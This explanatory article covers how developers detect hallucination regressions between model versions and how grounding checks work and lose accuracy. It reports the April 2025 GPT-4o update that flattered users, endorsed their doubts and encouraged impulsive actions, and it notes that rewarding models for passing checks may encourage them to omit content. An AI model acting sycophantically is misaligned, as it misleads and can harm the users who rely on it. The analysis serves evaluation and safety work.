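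Standard calculators make it easy to miscalculate how many questions a test needs. Kotawala calculates that a paired test needs 1,028 questions to distinguish 65% accuracy from 60% when the two models' results are moderately correlated. Three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala checked lead to 515 if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way. Even MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten.

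### Errors within one document

These calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. But many grounding tests include several questions about the same document, and a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong.

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example cover 100 documents, with ten questions on each. The 50 newly wrong answers all come from ten documents, five from each, and the 30 newly right ones come from six. The evidence is then closer to ten documents against six than to 50 questions against 30. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Score each question 1 if it is newly wrong, −1 if newly right and 0 otherwise, and subtract the overall average. Then

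standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over documents of (total score in the document)²)

This gives 0.02, more than double the earlier figure, and *z* falls from 2.2 to 1.0. The regression is no longer significant.

When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models, the standard error rose by 10% on one reading test, RACE-H, but tripled on another, DROP, which asks many more questions about each passage. Tripling the standard error loses as much precision as discarding eight-ninths of the questions. A developer will usually get a more precise comparison from 500 documents with two questions each than from 100 documents with ten.

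### False alarms across many topics

An overall rate can hide a decline in one subject, so developers often break results down by topic. But if they test 20 topics separately and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse or better.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm across 20 topics to 5%. The developer ranks the topics by *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The smallest *p*-value has to be below 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next below 5%/19, and so on until one fails. This correction makes regressions hard to detect in topics with few questions. On a topic with 50 questions, the new version could get nine wrong that the old version got right, with no improvements on the others, and still not meet the first threshold.

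Kübler and colleagues suggest ways to combine results across topics into a single decision. Pooling all the questions works best if the decline is spread across topics. If only one topic has declined, it is better to take the largest drop in any topic and compare it with simulations of the largest drop expected by chance. Both methods detect a decline somewhere, but a developer still needs enough questions on each topic to locate it. A sensible compromise is to choose a few high-stakes topics in advance, give them several hundred questions each, and use new questions to retest any other topic with a surprising result.

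### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The hallucination rate can stay the same while many questions flip. If 60 answers become wrong and 60 become right, McNemar's *z* is zero, but users now get false answers to 60 questions that the old version answered correctly.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE*, a study of updates to open models, that this matters because users form a mental model of what a system can do. Someone who has learned that a chatbot is reliable on tax deadlines may have stopped checking those answers. If the answers became wrong, that person would be slow to notice, and better answers on another subject wouldn't make up for the errors.

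Published flip rates use different denominators. Echterhoff and colleagues divide negative flips by all questions, which gives 5% in the worked example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the questions the old version got right, which gives 50 out of 900, or 5.6%, if every answer without a hallucination counts as right. The gap is much wider when the old version is weak. If it got only 200 questions right, 50 flips would be 5% on the first definition and 25% on the second.

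A small gain in average accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small open models, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. On balance, the Llama update made answers worse in physics, and the Qwen update made them worse in law.

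Cacioli's definition of "reliably" is loose. For Llama, a change of two answers in ten was enough, and a model that gets a question right half the time will often vary that much by chance. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the test showed that chance could also explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse. The Llama result held up better. Many of the changes were also large. Among the questions that counted as changed for Llama, the median change was five answers in ten.

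Asking each question only once is an unreliable way to find which ones have changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli found that a single run at zero temperature missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. A developer who wants a list of the questions the model got worse at, and not just a rate, therefore needs several answers to each.

#### Flips without new weights

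An update to document search can also cause negative flips. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search method with each of three newer ones that match text by meaning or by learned term weights. All three found relevant passages for more questions overall. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best method raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959, but 63 of the original 1,600 no longer had one. When only the top result counted, the new methods failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions where the keyword method had succeeded, depending on the method and the collection.

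The losses also depend on how many relevant passages must be found. On questions that need several passages, the new methods lost about 2% of the old successes when success required only one relevant passage in the top ten, but 12% to 17% when it required all of them. The study mainly measures search results, not answers, and a model can sometimes answer correctly without the missing passage. But losing the only supporting document is a serious problem for a grounded answer.

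#### Reducing flips

In Irankhah and Arif's tests, combining the old and new search rankings cut one method's losses from 97 questions to 23, but also reduced the net gain by about a quarter. For models, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on to follow the new version where the add-on's own predictions are correct and the old version where they aren't. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, but requires access to both models' weights.

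Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips so that a system could send risky questions back to the old model. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was a useful warning on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer often helped on harder maths and code. Falling back on the old model also requires paying to keep it running, and becomes impossible when the provider retires it.

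### Why ordinary software tests don't carry over

In ordinary software, a regression test checks one behaviour, and a single failure usually means someone introduced a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that language models need a different approach. In their case study, models labelled text as toxic or non-toxic. They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, using four prompts, on 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten updates and 80 comparisons.

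Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. An update's effect could differ between the two sets of texts. For example, moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by an average of 12 points on the online comments but lowered it by 17 on the GitHub discussions.

Individual answers changed too often to serve as pass-or-fail tests for a release. Of all predictions, 10.9% went from right to wrong, and nearly nine in ten of the updates that improved accuracy still broke at least one correct prediction. An overall average is too coarse, so Ma and colleagues propose testing "slices", or groups of similar items, and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the items but 90% of the regressions.

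The prompt also needs a version number. Between two snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell by almost 10 points with the simplest prompt but rose by about four with a prompt that included examples. A prompt that described toxicity in detail scored best on those comments for the first four models, but on the newest model it scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples. A developer who tests an update with only the old prompt may therefore reject a model that would do well with a different prompt.

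Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Regressions also occur on items where the model's answers are stable. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that a model always or never gets right. This nearly halved one test while keeping most of the questions that changed, but they tried it on compressed copies of a single model. The regressions on stable items are a reason not to drop such questions, since a new version may well fail on questions that the old one always got right.

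Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments in the case study were toxic, so a program that called everything non-toxic would be 95.9% accurate, more than any model achieved with any prompt. Higher accuracy on these comments may partly mean that a model flagged fewer of them, although the researchers saw similar results with a measure that accounts for missed toxic comments. The models also date from 2022 and 2023, and toxicity is largely a matter of judgement. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about hallucinations in current models, but the arguments for testing slices, recording prompts and repeating runs don't depend on them.

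### Contracts and release gates

A release gate is a rule that keeps a new version from users until it meets set conditions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes gates for companies that build on someone else's model and can't control when it changes. The company first writes a "production contract" that lists what the model must and must not do, with measurable limits. It then groups its tests by risk, runs each test several times and scores each group separately. If any group's score breaks its limit, the gate holds back the update while someone reviews it. The team can then change the prompt, adjust the workflow or fall back on another model, and test again.

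For example, the contract for an assistant that writes code for a company's servers might require more than 95% of its database code to pass the tests, all structured data to follow the correct format, and no code to violate the security rules. A pharmacy chatbot's contract could similarly set one limit for false answers about opening hours and a much stricter one for invented doses.

To test whether the idea was workable, the team wrote 25 programming prompts in three groups: authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4 and 4.5; and Haiku 3.5 and 4.5), entering them by hand on Anthropic's website. They ran the code against tests where feasible and inspected the format themselves.

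Database and authentication functions remained stable, while tasks involving JSON, a common format for structured data, varied more. Sonnet 4.5 stopped early with errors on some of these, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed list-processing tasks, and some models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while several newer models returned an empty result. Whether the empty result is a regression depends on the contract, and a company worried about hallucinations may much prefer an empty field to an invented one.

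Chishti and colleagues conclude that testing by risk category can find regressions that overall scores miss. This is plausible, but their study doesn't show it, and Cacioli's results in physics and law are better evidence. The study reports no overall score and no failure rate for any group, so readers can't check whether an average would have hidden the problems. Several of its comparisons are between models of different sizes, not successive versions of one product. The website doesn't show which snapshot produced the answers, and none of the prompts tested for hallucinations.

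A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the team takes as a sign of a silent change to the servers. But they also report that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been ordinary variation. The researchers call their work exploratory and say they chose their limits by intuition. The work shows that a small team can write contracts and apply them by hand, but it doesn't establish how many bad updates a gate would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

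Checking a strict limit takes far more than five runs. A model that breaks a rule 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. To be 95% confident that a model invents doses in fewer than 1% of answers, a developer would need about 300 answers with no invented doses.

An inconclusive test also shouldn't count as passing the gate, because almost any update would pass with a small enough suite. One solution is to choose the largest rise the company could tolerate and release the new version only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. In the worked example, the interval runs up to 3.75 points, so the update would fail if the limit were two points. It would still fail if *z* had been only 1.4, since the interval would then have been even wider.

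### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can pass a gate that tests for the wrong things. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was sycophancy rather than factual error, and OpenAI gives no figures on whether false statements became more common.

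The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

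The A/B test was a weak safeguard against flattery because users often enjoy it, so the test partly rewarded it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this may have contributed to the model's flattery. The test would also be a weak safeguard against hallucinations, because users who don't know the answer can't mark down a plausible false one.

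OpenAI's written standard didn't help either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. In Chishti and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had a contract but no test for the sycophancy section.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback that there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It could reverse the update quickly because it still had the old version ready, so other developers have good reason to keep one available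 for the first weeks after a release.

Before this episode, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases, so it could have released an update that raised the hallucination rate even if the tests had detected the rise. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination as a reason to stop a launch, even when the evidence is imperfect or A/B results look good. It didn't say how large an increase would be enough to stop one.

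## How does a grounding check work?

A grounding check compares the claims in a model's answer with the documents the answer should be based on, and flags the claims those documents don't support. Developers run these checks on test answers, which would take people far too long to read, and on live answers before customers see them. In most published tests on naturally occurring hallucinations, the best checks have had error rates of about 15% to 40%.

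### One answer, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy gives its chatbot this invented leaflet:

> Each tablet contains 500 mg of paracetamol. Adults may take one or two tablets at a time, and no more than eight in 24 hours. Leave at least four hours between doses. Do not take with other products containing paracetamol.

A customer asks how to take the tablets. The chatbot replies that adults can take up to eight in 24 hours, that they should wait at least two hours between doses, and that Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen.

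The check first splits the answer into claims. There are three here, but a single sentence can contain several. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small, cheap check of the same name, gives an example from a summary of an interview: some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, and one is wrong because the expert in the interview accepted that airlines can't control the weather. Some checks also replace pronouns at this stage, so that "they should wait" becomes "adults should wait".

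Next, the check looks for the passage that bears on each claim. It can read all of a four-sentence leaflet, but it has to search a long manual, and if the search misses the right page, a claim that the manual supports will look unsupported.

The check then scores how well the passage supports the claim, usually from 0 to 1, and compares the score with a threshold. The scores in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.5, the default in MiniCheck.

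| Claim | Closest passage | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to eight tablets in 24 hours | "no more than eight in 24 hours" | 0.97 | Supported |
| At least two hours between doses | "at least four hours between doses" | 0.03 | Unsupported |
| Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen | None | 0.08 | Unsupported |

The last two claims get the same verdict, although the first of them contradicts the leaflet and could lead to an overdose, while the second is true and harmless. MiniCheck is designed to treat contradicted and unmentioned claims alike. Other checks distinguish between them, which helps a developer decide what to do next.

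The check commonly does one of four things: pass the answer, flag the doubtful claims, block the whole answer, or send it back for rewriting. Blocking would also withhold the correct eight-tablet limit from the customer. A rewrite could change "two hours" to "four hours" and drop the remark about acetaminophen, but the new answer would need checking too.

If there are several documents, MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the best result:

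support(claim) = max over documents of score(document, claim)

One supporting document is therefore enough, even if another contradicts the claim. If the pharmacy had left the chatbot an outdated leaflet that gave a two-hour gap, the dangerous claim would pass. The rule also assumes that a single document can establish each claim, so a claim that combines facts from two documents may fail.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. According to *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 separate facts. If a check wrongly rejected 2% of sound claims, and its errors were independent, it would reject at least one claim in about 45% of flawless biographies containing 30 claims.

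Splitting answers into claims may not be worth the expense. In the 2024 tests, it raised GPT-4's accuracy as a checker by only 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, while costing two to four times as much. Many checks therefore score whole sentences or whole answers. The main advantage of splitting is showing which part of a sentence is wrong.

### The main designs

| Design | Input | Output | Training data | Cost | Typical failures |
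|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | A claim or answer, and a document | A support score | Thousands of labelled pairs | Cents for 13,000 claims | Gives no reasons; struggles with scattered evidence |
| Language-model judge | An answer, a document and a rubric | A verdict, often with reasons | No special training; sometimes a few labelled examples | About $100 for 13,000 claims with GPT-4 in 2024 | Verdicts change with the prompt |
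| Citation check | A claim and the source it cites | Whether the source exists, and whether it supports the claim | None for the lookup; as above for the comparison | A search for each source, plus reading its text | Can't open the text; accepts a real but unsuitable source |

#### Small entailment classifiers

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. A small entailment classifier learns this relation from examples, and the hard part is getting enough realistic ones. Suppose the chatbot had told the customer to take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. That is correct, but to see that it follows from the leaflet, the reader has to combine two sentences and multiply 500 mg by eight.

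The MiniCheck team had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact takes two sentences to establish. Deleting one of the two produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The team also had GPT-4 summarise passages from real documents, then removed each passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts lost their support. These methods produced 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 more from ANLI, an existing collection of difficult entailment questions.

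The best model has 770 million parameters and almost matched GPT-4 in 2024. It checked about 13,000 claims for $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. But it returns a number without an explanation, and all its training examples are in English.

HHEM, from the company Vectara, is smaller still. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Vectara, report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that its open version has 110 million parameters. The company keeps some training details confidential, but the data included the training portion of RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Vectara used HHEM to rank more than 130 models by the share of their summaries that contained a hallucination. Any systematic mistake in this one classifier would have affected the whole ranking.

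#### Language-model judges

A judge needs only instructions, so a developer can set one up in an afternoon, but its accuracy depends heavily on how those instructions are worded. When Tamber and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assess summaries of meetings, it was 68.8% accurate with one published prompt and 83.4% accurate with another. A developer who changes a judge's prompt therefore needs to retest the judge against human labels.

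Examples can help more than instructions. The same team built FaithJudge, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people found in them. On FaithBench, a difficult set of summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% with these examples and at most 68.8% without them. But FaithJudge needs people to have already annotated summaries of the article, so it works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles but not for a chatbot that receives new documents every day.

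#### Checks on citations

A citation check works much like the judge in HalluHard. It looks up the cited work, then tests whether its text supports the claim, so it can report reference errors and content errors separately.

The lookup is the easier part if the catalogue is complete. The checker can't compare the content when the full text is behind a paywall or in a file it can't open. Even a real, accurately quoted source may be the wrong one. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a 2024 account of tests on AI legal research tools, reports hallucinations in at least one in six queries, even though these tools retrieve documents before answering. It also notes that finding the right authority is hard even for lawyers, because law develops through judges' opinions over time. A chatbot could accurately quote a ruling that a higher court has since overturned, and the citation would pass the check.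 The research was later published in a peer-reviewed journal as *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025).

### A commercial check

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a grounding check as part of its Bedrock service. The product's documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, describes two scores for each response. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response addresses the user's question. For example, if the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and a user asks for Japan's, "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, while "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance.

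The developer sets a threshold for each score, anywhere from 0 to 0.99. With both thresholds at 0.7, the check blocks any response that scores below that on either measure, or just reports the result if the developer prefers. A higher threshold blocks more hallucinations but also more good answers. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversations and reasoning, but doesn't say what share of hallucinations the check would catch at that setting. The developer has to measure that on labelled examples from the product.

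The check has two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, penalises anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so it might well mark down the 4-gram limit. Classic also doesn't support conversational uses such as the pharmacy's chatbot. Standard handles reasoning and conversation, and gives more consistent scores to answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

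The same response can score differently in the two tiers, so the old thresholds need retesting after a switch. A developer can also switch tiers by accident, because an update sent through the API replaces all of a guardrail's settings, and the check goes back to Classic if the update omits the tier. The switch could look like a sudden rise in hallucinations even though the model hasn't changed.

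Both tiers accept up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of query and 5,000 of response. The relevance check processes long inputs in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is relevant. When an application displays text as the model writes it, a user may read an irrelevant response before the check has flagged it.

AWS also offers Automated Reasoning checks, which can run alongside the grounding check and compare responses with a policy that the developer has written as formal rules. A dosage limit is easy to write as a rule, but most of what a chatbot tells people would be much harder to formalise.

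### Accuracy against human labels

To measure a check's accuracy, researchers have people label claims as supported or unsupported, then compare the check's results with those labels. Most claims are supported, so a check that passed everything could look very accurate. Researchers therefore usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims the check flags) and specificity (the share of supported claims it passes), so that guessing scores 50%.

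LLM-AggreFact, assembled by the MiniCheck team in 2024, combines ten sets of human-labelled claims from news summaries, meetings, search answers and Wikipedia. On these sets, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and the best MiniCheck model 74.7%. The benchmark has since gained an eleventh set, taken from RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open model, or about 76.7% on the original ten sets. The latter figure is only slightly higher than GPT-4's, though Qwen3-32B was far from the strongest model of its time.

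Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and a related set because an earlier study found that 6.6% of the original items were mislabelled and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Even a perfect check would be marked wrong on the mislabelled items. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also warns against treating human labels as fixed truth, and cites research in which relabelling substantially changed the results.

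*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is deliberately harder because it uses articles whose summaries popular detectors had disagreed about. Eleven annotators labeled 660 summaries by ten models. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 57.7%, and the open version of HHEM scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing. FaithJudge has since done much better.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, the newest of the large human-labelled sets. It has 3,224 samples, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Each sentence got up to six human votes, because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. The best check, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge, caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but 40% of its flags were false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current judges would probably do better, although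 the study doesn't show by how much.

Two detectors from later in 2026 take different approaches. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a second language model to read the source, question and answer without writing anything. A simple statistical model, fitted to 15,090 labelled responses, then estimates from that model's internal activity whether the answer contains a hallucination. On RAGTruth, the detector's AUC is 0.88 to 0.89, so it ranks a hallucinated response above a sound one almost nine times in ten.

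*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) presents a check that covers code and software tool output as well as documents, and marks the exact words that lack support. It scores 0.69 out of 1 overall for marking the correct words, but 0.60 on answers from coding agents. Those answers often contain new code, which no source could be expected to include, and some of their errors are misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

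A fairly accurate grounding check can still raise mostly false alarms if hallucinations are rare. With o3-mini as judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 sound ones, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. Suppose it performed equally well on a product where only 5% of summaries contain a hallucination. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would flag about 41 of the 50 bad ones and about 126 of the 950 good ones, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Ordinary summaries are probably easier to judge than those in FaithBench, but a developer who blocks every flagged answer should expect to lose many good ones.

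### Why scores differ between test sets

Tamber and colleagues ran the same checks on four sets of summaries. The table shows each check's balanced accuracy when judging a whole summary at once. Both language-model judges used the same prompt, without FaithJudge's examples.

| Check | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
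| MiniCheck (7-billion-parameter version) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

Much of the difference comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the items in FaithBench. They used HHEM and GPT-4o to find the disputed summaries, which puts those two at a disadvantage. MiniCheck and o3-mini weren't used in the selection, but they also scored 12 to 24 points lower on FaithBench than on the other sets, so the summaries must be hard for checks in general.

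A detector's score also depends on where the hallucinations came from. For HaluEval, an older dataset, researchers told a model to produce wrong answers. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 0.996 on those answers. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a check catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect. On natural hallucinations from RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the same type of detector scored about 0.67. Deliberate errors seem to have a recognisable style, and a detector can learn that style without learning to compare an answer with its source.

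Long documents make the task harder. On TRIVIA+, the trained detector's F1 fell from 0.73 with sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 with those over 5,000, while the Claude judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. A test on short news articles would therefore be a poor guide for a company that wants to check contracts.

Test sets also define hallucination differently. Bao and colleagues label an unsupported statement "benign" if it is true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it, as most people would accept the remark about acetaminophen. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a clearly unwanted hallucination, and the figure rises to 84% when benign and questionable cases are included. GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the narrow definition but a higher one under the broad definition. A check built for one definition will appear to make mistakes on a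 test set that uses the other.

Labels that come from a language model can make grounding checks look far better than they are. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a model's, the F1 score of a judge given a few examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93, because the judge agreed with another language model more often than with people. Before relying on a published accuracy figure, a developer should find out whether people or a model labelled the data.

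### A check on agents' legal work

An AI agent works through a task in many steps and may produce a long document. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark in which agents work from a closed set of documents about a client's case. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In one public example, the agent has to write a report on which contracts in a planned takeover restrict a change of ownership.

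Three judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the work against a rubric of 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria. In a separate grounding check, one judge lists statements that appear to contradict the documents, cite content they don't contain, or have no basis in them. A second judge then re-examines each item, dismisses the weak ones and grades the rest as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single one reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the three rubric judges who passed the work on every criterion.

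These were selected results on 3 December 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, with every model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passed the most criteria of the three but got the lowest score, probably because of its hallucinations. Hallucinations can't explain why even the leader scored only 20.8%, because an average of 0.03 material hallucinations per task can affect at most 3% of tasks. Astra for Law failed 5.6% of the criteria, or about three in a typical task, and a judge can withhold credit for a single failure.

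The grounding check probably misses some hallucinations, because the second judge can remove items from the list but not add any. The choice of checker may also affect the counts. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and among the 15 leading entries, only OpenAI models had fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the three rubric judges favoured their own model families, but that finding applies to the rubric scores and doesn't rule out bias in the hallucination counts.

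The check also excludes citations to case law, statutes and legal doctrine. An agent could invent a precedent without being flagged, so a law firm would still need someone to look up every cited authority.

### What groundedness leaves out

A grounded answer can still be false, like the "30 days" answer from the shop's outdated handbook. If a printing error in the pharmacy's leaflet had changed four hours to two, the check would have passed the chatbot's dangerous advice and failed the correct advice.

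A grounding check also can't show whether a claim from the model's memory is true. The leaflet supports neither "Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen", which is true, nor "Americans call paracetamol ibuprofen", which is false. A strict check would reject both, while a lenient one might accept both. To tell which is true, the developer needs another source, such as a medical reference work or a web search. When a model answers entirely from memory, there is no document to compare the answer with until someone finds one.

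Omissions are harder to spot because there is no claim to check. The chatbot never mentioned the leaflet's warning against taking other products that contain paracetamol. Someone also taking a cold remedy needs that warning, but an answer that gave only the eight-tablet limit would pass with a nearly perfect score. Shorter answers also contain fewer claims that could fail, so a developer who rewards a model for passing the check may end up with one that omits more. A rubric can catch omissions if someone has listed in advance what a complete answer must contain, as Harvey's experts do for each legal task.

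## Why does a grounding check lose accuracy when the model changes?

Developers train a grounding check on errors from the models they have at the time, or adjust a judge's prompt and threshold until its verdicts on those models' answers match people's labels. A new model may make different errors, and the check may catch fewer of them. The reported hallucination rate can then fall even if the true rate has risen.

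### How a worse model can look better

Suppose a check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the old model hallucinates in 10% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the check flags 80 of the 100 hallucinated ones and 45 of the other 900, so it reports a hallucination rate of 12.5%.

The new model hallucinates in 12% of its answers. Its errors are subtler, so the check's sensitivity falls to 60%. Out of 1,000 answers, the check now flags 72 of the 120 hallucinated ones and 44 of the 880 sound ones. The measured rate is therefore 11.6%, which looks like an improvement.

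The table adds the opposite case, in which the true rate falls to 2% and the check works as well as before.

| Per 1,000 answers | Old model | Worse model, subtler errors | Better model, same check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 80 | 72 | 16 |
| Hallucinated answers missed | 20 | 48 | 4 |
| Sound answers flagged | 45 | 44 | 49 |
| Reported rate | 12.5% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
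| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 62% | 25% |

With the worse model, more than twice as many hallucinations reach users. Staff who review the flagged answers would hardly notice a difference, because the share of flags that are correct drops by only two percentage points.

With the better model, three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. Staff who keep finding that flagged answers are sound will learn to ignore the check, including its 16 correct flags. The reported rate also understates the progress, since it halves while the true rate falls by four-fifths. The check would report a rate of 5% even for a model that never hallucinated.

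*HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, shows how most of a detector's flags can be wrong when errors are rare. People found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 reviews. The best detector caught all 20, but its false-alarm rate of 22.1% meant about 250 false alarms. Only about one flag in 14 was correct.

### Tests on unseen models

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct test across generations of models. It combined nine sets of human-labelled news summaries and sorted them by the kind of model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest contains later ones such as BART and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the nine checks on summaries of CNN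 and Daily Mail articles.

| Check | Oldest models | Early transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine checks did worse on the newest models' summaries than on the oldest models', by 1.5 to 23 points. The decline occurred even though Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each group. They also found that most recent progress in checking had been on summaries from older models, which made up most of the test data.

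The results were mixed on a second collection, XSum, where QAFactEval did better on the newest models (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%). Different annotators labelled different sets of summaries, so some of the decline may come from differences in their standards. The study is strong evidence that a check's accuracy depends on which models it is checking, but weaker evidence that accuracy always falls with newer ones.

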